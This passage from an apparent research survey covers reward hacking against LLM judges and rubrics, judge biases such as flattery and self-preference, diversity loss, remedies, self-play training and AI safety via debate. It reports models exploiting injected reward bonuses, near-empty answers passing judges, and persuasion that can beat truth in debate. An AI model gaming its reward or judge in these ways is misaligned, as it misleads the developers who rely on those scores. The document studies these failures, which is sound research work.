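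But a better judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel applied the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but on seven-point scales they scored 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised faults. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead. The panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, though that check didn't cover its overall preferences.

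Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the timing more closely by grading an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model every 20 training steps on questions outside its training set. On medical questions, the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the judge used in training rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

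### What judges overrate

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated some of the features that mislead judges by making pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature and had three people judge each pair. Across the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority's more than half the time. Three commercial models chose the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

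Human annotators were partly responsible for these habits. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one answer had a list or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time. They may have had good reasons, but a reward model can learn to reward the list itself.

To find out how much harm such a bias does, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. While training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they gave extra reward for particular words, a particular format, good wishes or self-praise. The model exploited this bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers.

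Training on medical prompts raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus for self-praise, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. Arena-Hard scores sometimes showed no such damage. In the two settings where the model did not exploit the bonus, it may have needed more time to discover it.

Some judges even accept answers with no substance. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed into answers of fewer than 30 tokens. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters kept marking these as correct, even though it had been given the right answer for comparison. They then tried ten responses with no substance on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On a set covering many subjects, the most successful response passed 70.5% of the time with the Qwen judge, 28.9% with GPT-4o and 4.1% with Claude 4.

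Judges also favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program could check. When an answer failed a criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass it if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, this bias shifted scores by up to ten points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that all eight of its medical judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding who wrote each answer made very little difference.

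Part of this self-preference may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour any text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. If so, using another company's model as the judge would only partly solve the problem, because much of the same text is predictable to different models.

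### Less varied writing

Preference training can make a model's writing more uniform even when the judge makes no serious mistakes. Suppose two stories are equally good and the model writes the more conventional one 60% of the time. If the reward model gives that story an extra 0.1 points, training with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.1 raises its share to 80%, and a coefficient of 0.05 raises it to 92%.

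*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes evidence that human annotators prefer familiar text, a tendency researchers call typicality bias. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction written by language models, discusses two related findings. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced the names, settings and professions that keep recurring in models' stories to preference data, not to the pretraining text. West and Potts (2025) found that pretrained models did better than their preference-trained versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing.

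Karouzos and colleagues (2026) found that much of the variety disappears before preference training, during fine-tuning on demonstrations. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) describes an experiment that taught models the form of a metaphor without showing them any of the metaphors under study. The models' output still concentrated on a few metaphors. Fine-tuning strongly amplified tendencies the pretrained model already had but didn't create new ones, so more varied demonstrations may not help much.

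Some of the drop in variety is harmless, because a model that writes less nonsense also writes fewer different things. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Shypula and colleagues that preference-trained models are more varied when only good answers are counted. But it also cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature can't restore variety that training has removed. For a model meant to write better than its sources, the danger is that training removes unusual good ideas along with unusual bad ones.

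### What the remedies achieve

Karpathy expected that if a developer retrained the reward model on the answers that fooled it, the developer would just find new ones the next time. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of such retraining, in most cases with eight repetitions. Their models were tiny, with 410 million parameters for the policy and 70 or 160 million for the reward models. In place of people, a reward model with seven billion parameters compared new answers for each of 1,000 prompts in every round.

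The best approach was to train each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from its original weights. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero when the policy moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive over the same range. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method. Policies that continued training from an over-optimised version didn't recover.

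Retraining a judge works best on faults that developers already know about. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty answers, marked as wrong, to a judge's training data, and the retrained judge accepted almost none of the ten test responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar method against flattery, jargon and other faults, but it only reduced the judge's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

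Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found that using a group of judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues gained little from averaging small reward models, but more from averaging larger ones. The refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, though a human judge might have caught them.

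Yang and colleagues varied the rubric instead of the judge. At each step they ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria, so the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Ignoring about half raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Peak scores were hardly any higher, though, and the science score still fell by more than 16 points after its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, which could be combined with this method.

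A limit on KL divergence keeps the model's answers close to the kind the judge was trained on, but it also prevents improvements that would take the model further away. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping early, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the penalty didn't prevent the decline.

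Stopping training early avoids the decline if the developer knows when to stop. The training score doesn't show when, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes little compute and doesn't need an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was removed. The gap narrows as the model learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the panel's score used the same rubric, so the signal can't measure anything the rubric leaves out. Stopping early also only preserves the best result so far, and improving on that result requires a better judge.

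Checking the judge against people's judgements adds new information, but people have their own biases, including a liking for lists and familiar prose. Real outcomes, such as Lin and colleagues' experimental results, are better because they can show that everyone's expectations were wrong. They can keep postponing the limit only if they arrive as fast as the model finds new kinds of answer, which they rarely do for essays or advice.

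### Why a proof checker is different

Karpathy called the reward in Go "impossible to game", and a proof checker comes close to that. Lean differs in kind from any learned judge, however accurate, because it checks whether a proof is valid instead of estimating whether it looks like a good one. It applies the same check to strange proofs as to familiar ones, so unless the software has bugs, searching harder doesn't turn up false proofs with high scores. In the curve for choosing the best of n answers, β would be zero, and quality would never fall as n grew.

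However, it applies only to whether the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Someone still has to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intended, as the dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed. Someone also has to judge whether the theorem is interesting or the proof readable. A proof checker is just another incomplete measure of all these qualities. Unit tests are even less secure, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested case.

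If a developer trains an essay-writing model on whether its quotations match their sources, a high score will still mean accurate quotations however long the training runs. But the model might learn to quote more than the argument needs, and only a reader or a fallible judge could penalise that.

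## Can self-play be set up in language?

AlphaGo Zero had an opponent of its own strength, rules that fixed every legal move, and a final score. Self-play in open-ended language needs a substitute for each. A copy of the model can be the opponent, usually by setting problems instead of playing moves, and the rules for this exchange are easy to write. The score is much harder to replace, because a model's answer to its own question doesn't by itself produce a win or a loss.

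Training on majority votes or self-certainty doesn't need reference answers, but it still uses questions that people collected. Self-play replaces these with questions that models write. *LongZero* (2026) lists several ways to check answers to such questions, including running code and pairing a model that writes problems with one that solves them.

### Schaul's three conditions

Silver and Sutton expect an agent that learns only from human text to become an echo chamber. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) argues instead that a language agent in a closed system could go far beyond its starting knowledge, as a circle of philosophers might if they talked undisturbed for thousands of years. In Schaul's setup, an observer outside the system judges the agent's performance but can't send the agent that judgment, so the agent has to learn from a proxy for it.

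He gives three conditions for this to work:

- **Feedback** has to be informative and stay aligned with what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it can't correct the feedback.
- **Coverage** means that the agent keeps producing data as varied as the tasks the observer cares about. A judge that always ranks the better essay higher doesn't help if the model never writes that essay.
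- **Scale** means enough computing power and memory. Schaul sets this aside as a temporary obstacle.

In his view, no current way of training language models gives adequate feedback for a closed system. Next-token prediction uses real text but doesn't match what people want from a model, and human preferences come from outside the system. A reward model can be part of the system, but the model being trained can exploit it.

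He proposes that the agent play many narrow language games, whose variety would supply the coverage. He defines a language game as an exchange, such as a negotiation or debate, with rules that a programmer can write as code and a score for each player at the end. Nobody knows how to score good use of language in general, but a negotiation can be scored by what each side obtained.

Somebody or something then has to choose the games. Schaul calls this a "meta-critic" and argues that its job is easier than grading single answers, because it only has to decide whether playing a game for a while did more good than harm. He leaves open whether a measure such as the speed of learning would be enough to guide it. The meta-critic would have to determine, for example, whether a month of negotiation games had improved the model's essays, which requires judging essays. But it would need one verdict per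 game instead of one per essay, so it would be practical for a developer to ask good human readers, although the system would then no longer be closed.

### Absolute Zero: Python decides

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets and solves coding problems. Each problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. In two of the three kinds of problem, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, or find an input that produces it. In the third kind, it has to write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Half the pairs stay hidden until the check, so a program that merely lists the visible cases fails.

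Python also screens the problems. A program has to run without errors, avoid certain risky packages and give the same output twice.

The solver earns 1 for a right answer. If s is the share of its attempts at a problem that succeed, the proposer earns

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, 0.125 for one it gets right seven times, and zero for one it never solves. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to problems the solver barely manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. That does no harm here, because Python's answer is correct however rarely the solver finds it.

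Training began with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on maths and coding tests rose from 39.8 to 46.8, and the score of a version specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated maths problems, scored 48.6. Larger code models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training problems, the smallest code model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving.

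These gains should be discounted somewhat, since Qwen models have also improved with random rewards. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from ordinary training on maths problems. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the 7B model already averaged 46.7, almost the same as the self-play model. So self-play may have replaced the usual further training without improving on it.

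### R-Zero: the solver's majority decides

Most subjects have no equivalent of Python. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore let the solver's own majority supply the answers. They started with two copies of one model, a proposer that writes maths problems and a solver that answers each of them ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

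1 − 2·|p − ½|

minus a penalty for writing problems that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 if five answers agree, 0.6 if seven agree and 0.2 if nine agree. The proposer then writes 8,000 problems, the software keeps those on which three to seven answers agree, and the solver trains to give the majority's answer. These are the average maths scores over four rounds:

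| Qwen3 base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and every model eventually declined, the smallest first. A model with 8 billion parameters rose from 49.2 to 54.7 in three rounds. According to the *R-Zero* web page, the same model reached 51.9 with problems from an untrained proposer, so nearly half of the gain didn't depend on the contest between the two copies.

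R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers to a question agree, whether or not they are right. This is often described as the solver being right half the time, but an ambiguous question with two readings could also split the answers evenly and get the full reward.

Hard questions also make the vote unreliable. Suppose a problem has one tempting wrong answer, and a coin toss settles any tie:

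| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of ten is right | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 73% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 |

The proposer earns most for the problems with the least reliable answers, and the answers seem to have become less reliable in practice. VentureBeat reports that the true accuracy of the majority answers fell below its first-round level of 79% as the problems became harder.

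### SPIRAL: the rules of the game decide

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to Schaul's narrow games. A model played against itself at noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and a simple negotiation. The winner gets 1, the loser −1, and a draw gives both 0. Nobody has to write problems, because the opponent's moves create them.

One side may have an advantage, such as moving first, so the training keeps a running average of the rewards for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a first player who wins 60% of games and loses the rest has an average of 0.2, and another win counts as 0.8. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

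After 400 steps of training only on games, Qwen3-4B-Base had improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of maths and other reasoning. Playing only Kuhn poker brought it to 43.4%. Fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a larger model brought it to 39.7%, so it learned more from playing than from imitation, as in Go. Liu and colleagues think the model carried over habits such as working through a problem case by case. Models that had already had further training gained much less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

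The model also got better at the games, but not exceptionally good. Across six games, three of them new to it, it won an average of 59.5% of matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 57.6% for Qwen's instruction-tuned model. In negotiation, the game closest to ordinary conversation, it won 33.2%, compared with 46.2% for the instruction-tuned model.

Training seems to benefit from an opponent that improves. When the model trained against a fixed Gemini model instead of itself, it went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it had learned to exploit that opponent. Near the start of self-play training, the model won 52.3% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. Near the end, it won 50.9%. Liu and colleagues take these nearly even results as a sign that self-play stayed challenging as the model improved, but the results would also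 be nearly even if the model had almost stopped improving at the games.

### Language Self-Play: a reward model decides

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried self-play on general requests. One model writes requests and answers each of them several times, and a separate reward model scores the answers. If V(q) is the average score of the answers to request q, and V is the average over all requests, the advantages are

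answer: its score − V(q)

request: V − V(q)

The proposer is therefore rewarded for writing requests that the solver answers badly. Absolute Zero gives no reward for a problem that the solver never solves, but this rule gives the highest reward for impossible ones. The published examples include a question from iteration 500 about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and a request from iteration 1,000 for instructions for building a submarine that can dive to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

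A KL penalty discourages gibberish, but some runs still degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score of up to seven points, which a frozen copy of the original model gives for a clear request and a useful answer. Both players receive this score, so the proposer no longer gains simply by making the solver fail. They report that training could then run stably more or less indefinitely, which does not imply that the model kept improving.

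The starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and GPT-4o compared its answers before and after training. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The original model would win about a third against itself, with the rest being ties and losses. Training without the second score gave 40.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of requests gave 40.9%, so the self-written requests were about as useful as the existing ones. But the reward model came from outside, and the solver could learn that model's errors just as easily from self-written requests.

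### Debate as a game

Debate offers a way to score claims that no program can check. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes that two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, as in Go, and a model can play against a copy of itself. The judge only has to follow the dispute down to a point small enough to settle, which doesn't require knowing the answer to the original question.

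Training on debate results favours the truth only if the truth usually wins. If the judge picks the truthful side with probability q, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the average reward for arguing the truth is 2q − 1. That is 0.2 if q is 60%, and −0.1 if q is 45%. Training also changes q, because both sides become more persuasive. AI systems can already out-persuade champion debaters, so a judge's weaknesses matter a lot.

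*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) only proposed debate in ordinary language, and its one experiment used images of handwritten digits. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) later reached the conclusion in its title. Recent work is more sceptical. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a model writes each turn of a debate from a fixed plan of evidence and conclusions, and a separate plan sets the style of reasoning that connects them. That style shouldn't affect an ideal judge, so if changing it alone changes the winner, training rewards presentation instead of truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also disputes, as its title indicates, that an honest debater can rely on honesty alone.

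*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also points out a theoretical problem with the original debate scheme, which could require the honest side to simulate an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 40, 2ⁿ growth means about a trillion steps, while n² growth means 1,600. The paper introduces new forms of debate in which the honest side can always succeed with polynomial effort, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But debate still leaves a small question for a person to judge, so any bias in that person's judgment remains.

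Related games have been useful in training. Liu and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues in which a contest between a prover and a verifier made a model's output easier to follow. That is useful because some of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts are hard to read. Zhao and colleagues mention SPC, a 2025 method that used self-play to make a model a better critic on tasks people had chosen. Better explanations and criticism could help with essays, but neither result shows that a model trained to win arguments will give truer answers to open questions.

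### Why the gains level off

Self-play took AlphaGo Zero from random moves to a level no person could match, but R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter solver peaked after 45 training steps. The four language systems also start from models trained on vast amounts of human text, and their gains of five to ten points look more like the first stage of ordinary further training than like AlphaGo Zero's improvement. One reason may be that none of them has anything like AlphaGo Zero's tree search.

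Two other explanations are that the tasks drift towards ones that teach nothing, and that the verdicts are wrong. Some of the experiments vary these separately:

| Training | Do the tasks adapt to the model? | Are the verdicts exact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL, fixed opponent | No | Yes | Levelled off |
| SPIRAL, self-play | Yes | Yes | Kept improving during 400 steps |
| Absolute Zero, 7 billion parameters or more | Yes | Yes | Still improving after 200 steps |
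| Majority vote on a large fixed set of problems | No | No | Rose, then fell |
| R-Zero | Yes | No | Rose, then fell |

Stale tasks slowed the learning but didn't reverse it when the verdicts were exact. Performance fell with majority votes, whether or not the tasks adapted. This fits the classification by He and colleagues, who group R-Zero with other methods that learn from the model's own agreement. The comparison is rough, since the models and tests differ. It also doesn't explain why Absolute Zero's smallest model seemed to level off despite adaptive tasks and exact verdicts; perhaps that model lacked the capacity to learn more.

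Variety in the tasks also matters. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's penalty for repetition, its maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Absolute Zero's proposer normally sees some of its past problems and has to write different ones. When it wasn't shown them, the average score fell from 46.8 to 43.8. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the average by only 1.4 points, so avoiding repetition helped more than learning to set good problems. R-Zero also has a filter that discards problems on which the solver's answers agree too much or too little. Removing it lowered the maths score to 47.4 and the general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. Unsuitable problems or unreliable answers could explain these drops, because the filter removes both.

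A small amount of human material helps limit drift. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human examples and selects problems of medium difficulty from both human-written and model-written ones. With Qwen3-8B-Base, this method scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero in maths. Since the solver also trained on some of the human problems, better tasks may not explain the whole difference.

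Self-play doesn't always plateau early. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained a model on self-made problems about images. Its average accuracy on visual maths rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds and to 56.6% after two more, with no sign of levelling off. Five rounds are too few to tell whether this method avoids the decline or only delays it.

Several other projects add a check from outside the model. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer and solver work with a search engine, so the questions can draw on documents that neither wrote. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) criticises R-Zero for relying on hand-set difficulty limits, and uses a program to verify every answer. These changes address weaknesses in self-play, but they move it towards tasks with checkable answers.

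*G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended generation, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver. Training the judge could let it keep up with a solver that would soon outgrow a fixed judge. But this training would also need a way to detect when the judge had preferred the worse of two essays, and more self-play among the same proposer, solver and judge can't provide that.
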